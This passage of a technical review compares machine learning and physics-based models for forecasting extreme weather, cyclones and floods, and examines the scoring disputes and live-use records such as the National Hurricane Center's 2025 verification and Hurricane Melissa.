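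|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HRES** | 53% | 65% | 38% | 62% |
| **GraphCast** | 30% | 50% | 9% | 68% |
| **Aurora** | 27% | 29% | 10% | 36% |
| **Pangu-Weather** | 18% | 50% | 4% | 76% |

HRES forecast about 152 heat records for every 100 that happened, and Aurora forecast 38. If an agency warned whenever the single forecast passed the old record, then for every 100 real heat records HRES would lead to 152 warnings and 47 misses, and Aurora to 38 warnings and 73 misses. Under the cost-loss rule, relying on HRES costs less than relying on Aurora, GraphCast or Pangu-Weather whenever protection costs less than about 23% of the loss it prevents. For severe events, protection typically costs roughly 1% to 20% of that loss, so an agency that takes single forecasts at face value still has good reason to prefer HRES, the physics-based model.

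However, an agency can adjust the models' forecasts before using them. When Biegert and colleagues split the scores into their parts, the models were similar in how well they separated records from other days, with Pangu-Weather the weakest. They differed mainly in miscalibration, which a user can partly correct. For example, a forecaster may know that when a certain model predicted 36°C in the past, the temperature often reached 39°C.

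Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured how much such a correction could achieve. They turned each single forecast for 2020 into a set of probabilities, based on what had followed similar forecasts from the same model. GraphCast then beat HRES for every type of record and every lead time they tried. These results show potential performance, because the researchers fitted the correction to the same year they scored. They used a grid with cells about 170 kilometres wide. In the 2022 test, with the same method, HRES did better at short lead times and no model was consistently better at longer ones. Zhang and colleagues had also found HRES better than GraphCast at distinguishing record days from other days, so it is still unclear which model's forecasts contain more information about extremes in the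 first few days.

In single forecasts, these machine learning models tend to underestimate how extreme record-breaking weather will be, as Zhang and colleagues found. They forecast temperatures that are too low in record heat and too high in record cold, and winds that are too weak when wind records are broken. An agency that uses these forecasts without correcting them will miss more records. Zhang and colleagues' broader claim that physics-based models forecast records better does not hold for ensemble forecasts of record heat, at least in 2022. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind records, and the single machine learning forecasts missed a larger share of wind records than of any other kind.

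### Ensembles on tropical cyclones

Researchers from the insurer AXA and the French institute INRIA ran a similar test on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) covers 178 hurricane-strength storms from around the world, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For each storm, it compares 15-day forecasts from machine learning ensembles and the European ensemble, each with about 50 members.

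Earlier studies had mostly measured the error of the average track. Chalumeau and colleagues turned the ensemble members' storm positions into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual location. By this measure, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than the European ensemble for about 90% of the storms they could score in 2025, and the operational version of GenCast did better for 78%. For the 2021–2023 storms the shares were lower, at 68% for an earlier version of GenCast and 58% for Nvidia's FourCastNet 3. The European ensemble was already running on its finer 9-kilometre grid by 2025, so the later result does not come from comparison with an outdated version.

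FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the European ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. Additional training on the centre's newer analyses had not corrected this. The machine learning ensembles were also too narrow, so real winds were too often stronger than in any member, whereas the European ensemble was too wide. An agency that relied on FGN alone might therefore warn the right stretch of coast but underestimate the storm. On this evidence, it would do better to take the track from the machine learning ensemble and check the strength against other guidance.

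The models' cyclones were too weak, but their winds strengthened realistically as the pressure at the centre fell. The rank correlation between wind speed and central pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

Two features of the test limit what we can learn from it about warnings. The researchers could score only 41 of the 53 storms from 2025, because each ensemble had to contain the storm in at least ten members at five or more lead times. They also chose storms that they knew had formed, so the test cannot show how often each ensemble predicts a cyclone that never appears, which an agency needs to know to set a warning threshold. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the machine learning ensembles, though with different models, seasons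 and scores.

### A model trained without strong hurricanes

Storms stronger than any in a model's training data are so rare that tests on past storms cannot easily show how the model would handle one. The alternative is to remove the strong storms from the training data, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan here is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example.

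They used FourCastNet, an early machine learning model from Nvidia that needs little enough computing to be trained many times. For one version, they removed from the training data every moment between 1979 and 2015 with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, which was a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

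One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in 24 hours in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from the fully trained model and the control reached Category 5 strength, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, then strengthening only slowly to a moderate Category 3. When the researchers started this version at a point when Lee was already stronger than anything in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

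The same version was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, weaker storms and storm tracks. A forecaster could not have detected the failure from its average scores or from the forecasts themselves, which would have shown a moderate hurricane.

The model could apply some of what it learned in one ocean to another. When the researchers deleted strong storms only from the western Pacific, the model still forecast that Category 5 storms there would strengthen, and it did about as well as the fully trained version on three of the 13. Deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics remained in all the training data, but they did not help. Those storms get their energy differently and have a different wind pattern.

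This result can be reconciled with Wessel and colleagues' because their heat records were local. A July temperature that would be unprecedented in London is common in Madrid, so a machine learning model may have learned from plenty of similar heat elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible example in rain, the unprecedented 2024 downpour in Dubai, which GraphCast forecast well. FourCastNet, however, failed when its training data included no comparable tropical storm from anywhere in the world. Agencies should therefore worry more about events unlike any in the global record than about events that are new only to their own district.

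The experiment tested a single older model. In a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh extended the warning to newer models, including GraphCast, GenCast and Aurora, because they also learn from only about 40 years of weather. That is reasonable, but confirming it would require repeating the deletion test on those models. Training one version of FourCastNet took about a week on four high-end chips, and training the newer models takes much more computing.

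### Whether accuracy leads to better decisions

The studies so far ranked models by how closely their forecasts matched the observed weather. Raeth and Ludwig tested whether that ranking holds when someone has to act on the forecast. They compared forecasts for Europe in 2021 from the European ensemble and ArchesWeatherGen, a machine learning ensemble, using 50 members of each.

Researchers simulated three kinds of user: a farmer who decides whether to protect crops from frost, a health agency that decides whether to protect people from heat, and a wind farm operator who decides how much power to promise. Each user took the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast, and the researchers then calculated what that action would have cost in the actual weather. They varied the temperature that counted as dangerous and the relative cost of acting, so each task represented many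 different users.

The two ensembles were similarly accurate 15 days ahead but led to different costs for farmers. Farmers with hardy crops paid up to 15% less by following ArchesWeatherGen than with the other ensemble, while those with sensitive crops paid up to 11% more. For dangerous heat ten days ahead, following ArchesWeatherGen cost up to 9% less at the highest temperatures. The wind farm results were much closer. One day ahead, ArchesWeatherGen was slightly less accurate on wind speed but slightly cheaper to follow.

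The ranking by accuracy therefore did not always hold, and a small change in the user's circumstances could reverse it. The percentages are the largest differences across many settings, and the cost functions are invented. Each ensemble was also scored against its own reference data, which could account for some of the difference at extreme temperatures. A health agency could not choose a model from these results, but it could use the same method with its own danger temperature and its own estimate of the cost of a missed heatwave.

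### How far a test on the past can go

Tests on past events have an advantage over live use because researchers can run several models on exactly the same days and count every forecast, including those for days when nothing happened. They can also repeat a test with a different score or reference, which is how most of the weaknesses described above were found. But a large number of cases can make a result seem more certain than it is. The 162,751 heat records of 2020 came from a much smaller number of heatwaves, such as the long one in Siberia early that year, so one unusual heatwave could shift the result for a whole region. Zhang and colleagues left separating the heatwaves to later research.

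A test on past events can also give a model information that no forecaster would have had at the time. The reanalysis that supplies the starting conditions for many machine learning forecasts uses observations from up to nine hours after the forecast's nominal start, compared with up to three hours for the European centre's analysis. Zhang and colleagues point out that this put HRES at a disadvantage, which makes its success on record-breaking events more convincing. The tests of WeatherNext 2 avoided the problem by starting the forecasts from operational data.

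Models also change faster than extreme events occur. A fair test needs years outside the training data, but developers keep adding recent years to that data, so there are always few disasters to test on. By the time researchers have scored a model on a few seasons, its developer has often replaced it.

Finally, these studies score raw or lightly corrected forecasts, not the warnings that the public receives. Wessel and colleagues call for tests of the whole process, including the blending of models and the judgement of meteorologists. A forecast can miss a record and still lead to a warning. If every member of an ensemble puts London one degree below the record it goes on to set, the forecast may still be hot enough to trigger the highest heat alert.

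## Tests on past events: flood forecasts

To turn a rain forecast into a flood forecast, someone must estimate how much of the rain will reach the river, and when. Google does this with a single machine learning model for rivers all over the world. Other hydrologists have challenged its main test of that model on past floods in detail. They rescored part of the published results under stricter rules and reached a very different conclusion. Much of the dispute is about what should count as predicting a flood.

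### From rain to an alert

The model forecasts daily average streamflow, the volume of water passing a point on a river. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which starts with a year of daily weather, including rain, snowfall and temperature, averaged over the river's catchment, the land that drains to that point. A neural network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) processes this record one day at a time and updates an internal memory, which can track slow changes such as snow building up and melting. A second LSTM continues from there, processing the weather forecast for the coming week and producing a range of possible flows, with their probabilities, for each day.

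The same storm affects a steep, rocky valley and a flat forest differently, so the model also receives facts about each catchment. The second version uses 92 of them, including elevation, soil, forest cover and reservoirs, according to Cohen, Amira and colleagues in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*.

People need more than a streamflow forecast to decide whether to leave home. The forecast is then compared with a flood threshold, such as the flow that the river reaches once every five years on average, and another model estimates where the water will go. *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping* (Gauch, 2026) outlines Google's current method, which starts from the flow's percentile (how high it ranks in that location's history) and estimates the probability that each patch of ground will be wet. Google publishes the results on its Flood Hub website and sends alerts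 to phones.

A test of streamflow forecasts therefore covers only one step in this sequence. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021) describes an earlier Google system for large rivers with gauges. The system checked the gauge data, forecast the river level, mapped the flood and distributed alerts. Only two of these four steps used machine learning.

### Rivers without gauges

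Hydrologists normally use long gauge records to adjust a model to each river. Only a few percent of the world's river basins have a gauge, and poorer countries tend to have fewer public records. Without a gauge, nobody can adjust the model to the river or check its past forecasts. The International Association of Hydrological Sciences made this problem its theme for 2003–2012 and reported at the end that hydrologists had made little progress.

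Google trains one model on thousands of rivers, so the model can learn how different kinds of catchment respond to rain and apply this to a river it has no records for. To test this, Nearing and colleagues divided 5,680 gauges into ten groups, trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth, then repeated the process until each group had been used for testing. They used only test years that were absent from the training data.

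This is a demanding test, but it can only use places that have gauges, so an agency on a river without one cannot look up the model's score there. Nearing and colleagues found, however, that they could use the catchment data to predict with about 73% accuracy whether the model would score above or below average at a hidden gauge. The model generally did better in smaller catchments and worse in dry ones.

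### The claim and its scoring rules

*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, published in *Nature* in 2024, claimed that Google's forecasts of extreme floods on ungauged rivers, up to five days ahead, were at least as reliable as the nowcasts (estimates of today's flow) of the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS). GloFAS is a physics-based system that the European weather centre runs for the European Commission.

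The researchers measured reliability with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate and precision. Precision is the share of forecast floods that happened, or 100% minus the false alarm ratio.

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The flood agency in the earlier example had a precision of 40% and a detection rate of 80%, so its F1 score was 0.53. A perfect record scores 1, and the score is close to 0 if either precision or the detection rate is close to 0.

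Three scoring rules mattered a great deal. Nearing and colleagues calculated separate flood thresholds for measured and modelled flows. They counted a hit if each flow crossed its own threshold within two days of the other. They reported results only for floods with return periods of one, two, five and ten years.

Under these rules, Google's model scored better than GloFAS at 70% of gauges for two-year floods. For ten-year floods it was better at 49% and tied at 27%. It predicted five-year floods about as well as GloFAS predicted one-year floods. The comparison probably favoured GloFAS because its developers had tuned it on some of the test gauges and years. However, when the researchers withheld whole climate zones from training, GloFAS did about as well as Google's model on some general measures of streamflow.

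The model's average F1 scores for five-year floods were modest, ranging from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the south-west Pacific.

### How one flood can be both a hit and a miss

Suppose a river reaches 1,000 cubic metres per second once every five years on average. The model tends to underestimate this river's flow, and the flows it produces reach only 800 cubic metres per second that often. The flows in one week are as follows.

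| Day | Measured flow | Modelled flow |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | 600 | 500 |
| **Tuesday** | 800 | 700 |
| **Wednesday** | 1,100 | 780 |
| **Thursday** | 900 | 850 |
| **Friday** | 700 | 600 |

The river crosses its threshold of 1,000 on Wednesday, and the model crosses its own threshold of 800 on Thursday. This counts as a hit under the *Nature* paper's rules because the crossings are within two days of each other. If the river's threshold applied to both, the result would be a miss, because the model never reaches 1,000. If the thresholds stayed separate but the days had to match, the result would be a miss on Wednesday and a false alarm on Thursday.

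Separate thresholds can also penalise a good forecast. If the measured and modelled flows both peaked at 900 the following month, the forecast peak would be exactly right. But the modelled flow would have crossed the model's threshold while the river stayed below 1,000, so the forecast would count as a false alarm under the original rules.

### The re-analysis

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, applied stricter rules to the model's published results for 5,065 gauges. They looked only at nowcasts, which should be easier than forecasts for the days ahead.

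They first kept the two-day window but used the measured threshold for both flows, and the F1 score generally fell, except for one-year floods. They then required both flows to cross their thresholds on the same day. For five-year floods, the median F1 score fell from about 0.42 to below 0.20, even with the original separate thresholds, so the timing rule alone was enough to cause the drop.

Li and colleagues next examined rarer floods, which the *Nature* paper had left out. Only about 260 of the gauges had recorded a 100-year flood, too few to score each river separately, so they combined the events from all rivers.

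| | 10-year floods | 50-year floods | 100-year floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection rate, original rules** | 34% | 21% | 14% |
| **False alarm ratio, original rules** | 68% | 79% | 83% |
| **Detection rate, strict rules** | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| **False alarm ratio, strict rules** | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The strict rules use the measured threshold and require the predicted and actual floods to fall on the same day. Under these rules, the model detected about 5% of 50-year floods, and only 2% of the 50-year floods it predicted happened. Li and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using the model for real warnings, and that so many errors could mislead people deciding whether to evacuate.

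### How far the criticism holds

Separate thresholds are a recognised way to correct a model whose flows are consistently too high or too low, as Li and colleagues accept. An agency could do this in live warnings by issuing one when the modelled flow reaches 800 instead of 1,000. This is close to Mylne's proposal, described earlier, to choose a warning threshold from the forecast's own record. An agency has little alternative on a river without a gauge, because the only long record is the modelled one. The original rule is therefore a reasonable test of whether the model can detect when a river is unusually high by that river's standards.

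It is a poor test of whether the model predicts the right amount of water, which an engineer needs to know to decide whether a levee will hold. Li and colleagues also argue that a model needs to match measured floods where gauges exist before anyone trusts it where there are none. That is fair, but their combined figures may exaggerate the problem. On a river where the modelled flow is far too high, the model will repeatedly cross the measured threshold, and a few such rivers could account for much of the false alarm total. An agency that corrected the bias would avoid many of these false alarms.

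The same-day rule is strict for daily data. If the water rises around midnight, an error of an hour or two can put the modelled flood on the wrong day. But a two-day window is too loose for a small river that rises and falls within a day. It also counts a flood predicted two days early the same as one predicted two days late, although only the early prediction leaves time to act. A one-day window, or one that depended on the size of the river, would be more informative than either.

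The results for very rare floods need particular care. The modelled flows cover only 1984 to 2021, so any 50-year or 100-year threshold is an extrapolation. A predicted 50-year flood also counts as a false alarm if a 30-year flood follows, although people who moved their belongings upstairs would probably still find the warning useful. Similarly, a 50-year flood counts as missed if the model predicted a 20-year flood, although an agency may have issued a warning based on that prediction. Li and colleagues respond that the size of a flood matters when officials choose whom to evacuate. They add that Zambia's plan for early flood aid uses a 20-year threshold, which is higher than any tested in the *Nature* paper.

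The most damaging figures come from the original rules, so they don't depend on any of this. Under those rules, the model missed 79% of 50-year floods, and 79% of the 50-year floods it predicted did not happen. The false alarms may be tolerable, because by the cost-loss rule, acting on these predictions is still worthwhile if protection costs less than 21% of the loss it prevents, which is often true of severe events. Under the strict rules, protection would have to cost less than 2% of the loss. The misses are harder to excuse, because a town that relied on these predictions alone would be unprepared for about four in five 50-year floods.

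GloFAS also scored lower under the strict rules, and Google's model still beat it. The *Nature* paper's comparison therefore holds for nowcasts, though Li and colleagues did not retest the five-day claim. The strict results do not support the paper's description of the forecasts as reliable for extreme floods. GloFAS is a weak benchmark in many regions, and countries with their own flood services often have locally tuned models that outperform it.

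Li and colleagues thank Nearing's team for comments on an earlier draft, but the team does not appear to have published a direct reply.

Neither side tested calibration. The model gives probabilities, but Nearing and colleagues scored only the middle of each range of flows.

### Version 2

The re-analysis concerns version 1, which Google has since replaced. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues published an evaluation of version 2 that covers about 1,220 gauges from 2016 to 2023. Version 2 uses a single continuous network instead of the two that handed over to each other, and it can still make forecasts when a source of weather data is missing. It also learned from many more gauges and uses forecasts from GraphCast, one of the machine learning weather models that underestimated record-breaking weather.

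Cohen and colleagues scored it with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the measured flow and its average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and always forecasting the river's average flow scores 0. For rivers whose records were in the training data, version 2's forecasts six days ahead were as good as version 1's nowcasts. For rivers hidden from training, the gain was only one day. Seven days ahead on those rivers, version 2's median score was 0.48, compared with 0.37 for version 1. Version 2 also scored 0.37 without GraphCast, so at that range the improvement on ungauged rivers came from better weather forecasts, not from a better river model.

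GraphCast helped the model follow the rise and fall of rivers, but it also made the forecast flows vary less than real ones. Cohen and colleagues link this to the squared-error training described earlier. Forecasts that vary too little are likely to underestimate flood peaks, especially several days ahead. The paper does not measure this effect, because it reports no scores for floods, only the NSE and similar measures that cover every day of the year.

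Several hydrologists raised concerns in the journal's public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026). Wenzhong Li, a reviewer, objected that the paper evaluates daily streamflow forecasts, which are only the core of a flood forecasting system, and that emergency managers need to know how high the river will peak and when, often to the hour. Another reviewer, Dai Yamazaki, noted that some rivers may have been missing from version 1's training data but included in version 2's. If so, some of the six-day gain would come from the extra records.

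Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, of BOKU University in Vienna, asked for detection rates and false alarm ratios at flood thresholds, as in the *Nature* paper. They also asked for reliability diagrams and a count of how often real flows exceed the top of the forecast range. These would be the first real test of the model's calibration. They cited research showing that the highest flow an LSTM can predict can be lower than the highest in its training data. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit in weather models.

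Google's authors had not replied on the journal's page by 3 November 2026. Version 2 is probably the better model of everyday streamflow, but an agency cannot tell from the paper how many floods the model would miss.

### Comparison with river forecasters

GloFAS runs without a local expert to correct it. In countries with a river forecasting service, the forecasts its staff issue are the more relevant comparison. *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for the California Nevada River Forecast Center, where forecasters run conventional river models and adjust them by hand.

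The study covered 50 sites from 2012 to 2022, with lead times from one hour to four days. The researchers gave the machine learning models the weather that was later observed, an advantage no live system could have. The forecasters had worked from weather forecasts with known biases, but they still did better, both at predicting flow in general and at flood alerts. According to a summary in Eos, a science news magazine, the machine learning models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy fell quickly as lead times grew. The summary attributes the forecasters' success to their ability to recognise a model's errors and allow for bad data.

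McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*, also compared a machine learning model with official US forecasts, but found nearly the opposite pattern. The official forecasts were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the model was significantly better after that. The model uses recent river measurements to estimate the state of the catchment, then predicts the flow from that estimate.

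The two studies used different models, so their conflicting results may reflect those models more than machine learning in general. The combined evidence does not justify Tran and colleagues' claim that human expertise is irreplaceable. Their result is still a good reason for an agency to test any new model against its own forecasters before relying on it. A country with no river forecasters faces a different choice, because it has very little to use in place of a global model.

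### Flash floods and the news

Flash floods typically begin within six hours of heavy rain and often happen far from any gauge, so there are few measurements to train a model on. In March 2026, Google added forecasts of urban flash floods to Flood Hub, using a separate model trained on news reports. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) explain in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* that Google's language model Gemini extracted the place and time of each flood from published reports to create a dataset called Groundsource.

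The flash-flood model uses the past week's weather and the forecast for the next day, along with facts such as how built-up an area is. According to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*, the model gives the probability of a flash flood within 24 hours for squares 20 kilometres across. It covers only squares with more than about 100 people per square kilometre, and it cannot predict floods caused by a dam or levee failure.

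Using news reports as the record of past floods makes false alarms hard to count. Suppose the model raises 80 alerts and floods follow 50 of them, but journalists report only 30 of those floods. The measured precision is 38%, but the true precision is 63%. Zlydenko and Cohen checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods. They conclude that the true precision is higher than measured, but give no corrected figure.

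The detection rate was measured against a different list, from the international disaster alert system GDACS, to see how well the model catches the floods with the greatest impact. The result gives little information about smaller floods. Because the two measures use different lists, they can't be combined into an F1 score or a table of hits and misses.

For comparison, Zlydenko and Cohen scored the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings in the same way and found a detection rate of 22% and a precision of 44%. They report that Google's model does about as well in many of the countries that floods affect most. The low US scores suggest that flash floods are hard to predict. They are also partly due to the method, which scores 20-kilometre squares over a whole day, although US forecasters write these warnings for particular places over a few hours.

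Training on news reports can also make the probabilities too low. The model learns how often a flood happens *and* gets reported, which in a city with few journalists could be much less often than floods happen. Its forecasts could match Groundsource perfectly and still be too low for the people living there, and an agency with a 5% warning threshold would then warn too rarely. This error is most likely in places with little news coverage, which are also the hardest places to check for it. Zlydenko and Cohen left out countries with fewer than ten floods on the list they scored the model against, and they acknowledge that many African countries have too few independent records to show how accurate the model is there.

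## Records of live use: cyclone and weather forecasts

Records of live use show how forecasts performed when nobody yet knew the outcome and a forecast helped only if it reached the forecaster in time. In tests on past events, researchers choose the dates and scoring measures after the weather has happened. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a detailed live record, scoring its official forecasts every year alongside the models its forecasters had available.

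### From trial to daily use

The center tested machine learning models with outside partners before using any for live decisions. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, says forecasters first used them operationally in late June 2025 (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The models came from Google DeepMind, the European weather centre and NAA, and forecasters used them as guidance alongside the physics-based models. Many were still in development, and forecasts from some did not arrive reliably enough for routine use, according to the center's annual *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

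In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which are automatic blends of several models. The most important, the corrected consensus, weights each model by its past performance and adjusts for its known biases. A forecaster preparing the official forecast in 2025 could ignore DeepMind's model, but one who follows a blend that contains it is partly relying on it, even if she doesn't look at it separately.

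### How the center scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, forecasters predict its position and strongest winds at eight lead times, from 12 hours to five days. After the season, staff compare these predictions with the "best track", a smoothed reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. The track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, and the intensity error is the absolute difference in maximum wind speed.

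Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the center also calculates skill:

skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. If the baseline misses by 200 miles and the forecast by 50, the forecast's skill is 75%.

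The center compares forecasts only on identical sets of cases. Most large physics-based models finish too late for the forecast they are meant to inform, so staff shift the previous run to match the storm's current position. They score these adjusted versions, which forecasters had at the time. If a model beats the official forecast on this test, the forecasters would have done better on average by copying it, although they could not have known that in advance.

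Consistency, a separate measure, shows how much a forecast for four or five days ahead changes from one six-hour cycle to the next. An official planning an evacuation needs a forecast that does not swing back and forth.

### The 2025 season

The center issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles (one nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles). The DeepMind figures are for the average of its 50 members.

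| Lead time | 12 hours | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Official forecast** | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| **DeepMind average** | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| **Corrected consensus** | 20.5 | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| **European physics-based model** | 22.4 | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| **Forecasts compared** | 193 | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

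Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's advantage from 12 to 72 hours as slight. Three days ahead, the difference looks slight when measured as skill (77% against 72%), but DeepMind's error was 18% smaller. At 36 hours, roughly when the center issues hurricane warnings, the gap in error was 7 nautical miles. That is small compared with a warning area like the one for Isaias, which stretched well over 100 miles along the coast.

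DeepMind's lead was larger in the eastern Pacific, where its track error four days ahead was 27% smaller than the official forecast's. The official forecasts there were the most accurate on record from one to five days ahead.

The intensity forecasts were much closer in accuracy. In the Atlantic, the official forecast was better by a knot at 12 hours and by 1.5 knots at five days, while DeepMind's was better by less than a knot from 36 to 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's at every lead time.

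These averages come from few storms. DeepMind's forecasts were not available for the first two of the 13 Atlantic storms, and only long-lived storms count toward the five-day figures. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to share errors. In September, Google updated the software that locates storms in the model's output, so the season's record mixes two versions of the system.

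Many news reports relied on earlier figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that his preliminary analysis ranked DeepMind's model first for track and intensity in both oceans. The official review broadly confirmed the track result, but in the eastern Pacific the corrected consensus had smaller intensity errors than DeepMind's model at every lead time.

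Neither set of figures is fully independent of Google. Franklin, Cangialosi, Martinez and Hogsett, the center's science officer, all co-wrote Google DeepMind's August 2026 *Nature* paper on the model. The scoring rules leave little room for favouritism, and the official review is more restrained about the model than most press coverage. A check by people who did not help develop the model would still be valuable.

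### The claim of an extra day

The *Nature* paper tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind reports that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade.

In live forecasts of Atlantic cyclone tracks in 2025, DeepMind's average error at three days was 66.5 nautical miles, almost the same as the European physics-based model's at two days, which amounts to a gain of about one day. At five days, the two models were about equal. DeepMind's three-day advantage over the official forecast was only about nine hours, because forecasters were already blending several models and correcting their errors. People who follow official forecasts should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the extra day gained over individual models.

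### The 2026 season so far

In Franklin's figures up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind again had the smallest track errors, up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind did only about as well as the official forecast on intensity, and the corrected consensus did better than both.

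The figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, and most of the season's strong storms were in the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) lists ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific alone. Isaias formed after Franklin's cut-off date. Brown says the machine learning models performed "quite well" on Isaias's track. The center published its 2025 review at the end of March 2026, so its official figures for 2026 are unlikely to appear before spring 2027.

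### Good on track, poor on strength

A model's good record on one measure may not carry over to another. In 2025 the European centre's machine learning model predicted tracks better than both the centre's physics-based model and the official forecast. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), using figures by Franklin and NOAA's Mark DeMaria, reports that the model showed no skill on intensity, meaning it did no better than a simple statistical baseline.

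The model learned from coarse reanalysis data, in which strong hurricanes look too weak, and training it to minimise error made its forecast hurricanes weaker still. Google avoided much of this problem by also training its model on the recorded wind speeds of past storms. Coarse physics-based models have a similar problem, and the European physics-based model also had little or no skill in forecasting intensity in 2025.

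In August 2026, the European centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies only to the single forecast. Local 10 notes that forecasters rely more on the ensemble, which still underestimates storm intensity.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025, a week before it reached Jamaica. The winds steering it were weak, and the models gave different forecasts of its path. The GFS, the main American physics-based model, wrongly predicted that it would turn away before reaching Jamaica. DeepMind's model was already correctly predicting both its path and its Category 5 strength, according to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025).

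About five days before landfall, Melissa's winds were about 45 miles an hour. The National Hurricane Center noted that all 50 members of DeepMind's ensemble showed it becoming a major hurricane, meaning Category 3 or above, and its forecaster predicted Category 4. Some physics-based hurricane models also predicted a major hurricane, even stronger than the one in the official forecast.

The next day, the center forecast that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica four days later. The forecast position was within 11 nautical miles of the storm's actual position, according to *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* by Reinhart, a senior hurricane specialist at the center.

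The storm's timing was still uncertain three days before landfall, when DeepMind's ensemble members ranged from one with the storm still over Jamaica four days after the forecast to one with it already past Cuba. The National Hurricane Center kept its forecast track towards the eastern side of the models' tracks, citing DeepMind's and the European centre's machine learning models as the best at predicting storm tracks that season. It also gave Jamaica nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall.

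By the day before landfall, the forecaster was blending the corrected consensus, the DeepMind average and other consensus aids. Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 185 miles an hour, matching the highest winds on record for an Atlantic landfall, and reached Cuba the next day. Reinhart's preliminary count is 93 deaths, including 45 in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti.

DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the official ones or slightly better. The official intensity forecasts beat every model up to four days ahead. Google DeepMind says its model helped the center make a historic forecast and issue an advance warning. The forecasters cited the model repeatedly in their notes, which supports the claim that it helped with the forecast. The notes do not show what warning the center would have issued without it, and the hurricane models that predicted a very strong storm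 might have led to a similar one.

Melissa is also weak evidence about the model in general, because a model that exaggerated every storm would have looked very good on this one (the forecaster's dilemma). In the same season, Hurricane Jerry did not strengthen as the official forecasts predicted. Rankings also change from storm to storm. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind's model beat the official forecast for Hurricane Erin up to 72 hours ahead, but The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* also lists a physics-based hurricane model among the best on Erin's track.

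Hogsett calls Melissa "just one example" and says traditional models did better in other cases. A Google DeepMind representative gave a similar caution in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025). The forecasts for Melissa also don't resolve the concern about storms unlike any in the training data, because earlier Atlantic hurricanes had been as strong.

### Does the official forecast still beat every model?

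In 2025, DeepMind's average predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast at seven of the eight lead times in the Atlantic and six of the eight in the eastern Pacific. These track results contradict Hogsett's reason for telling the public to follow the official forecast, which is that over many storms it is "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast".

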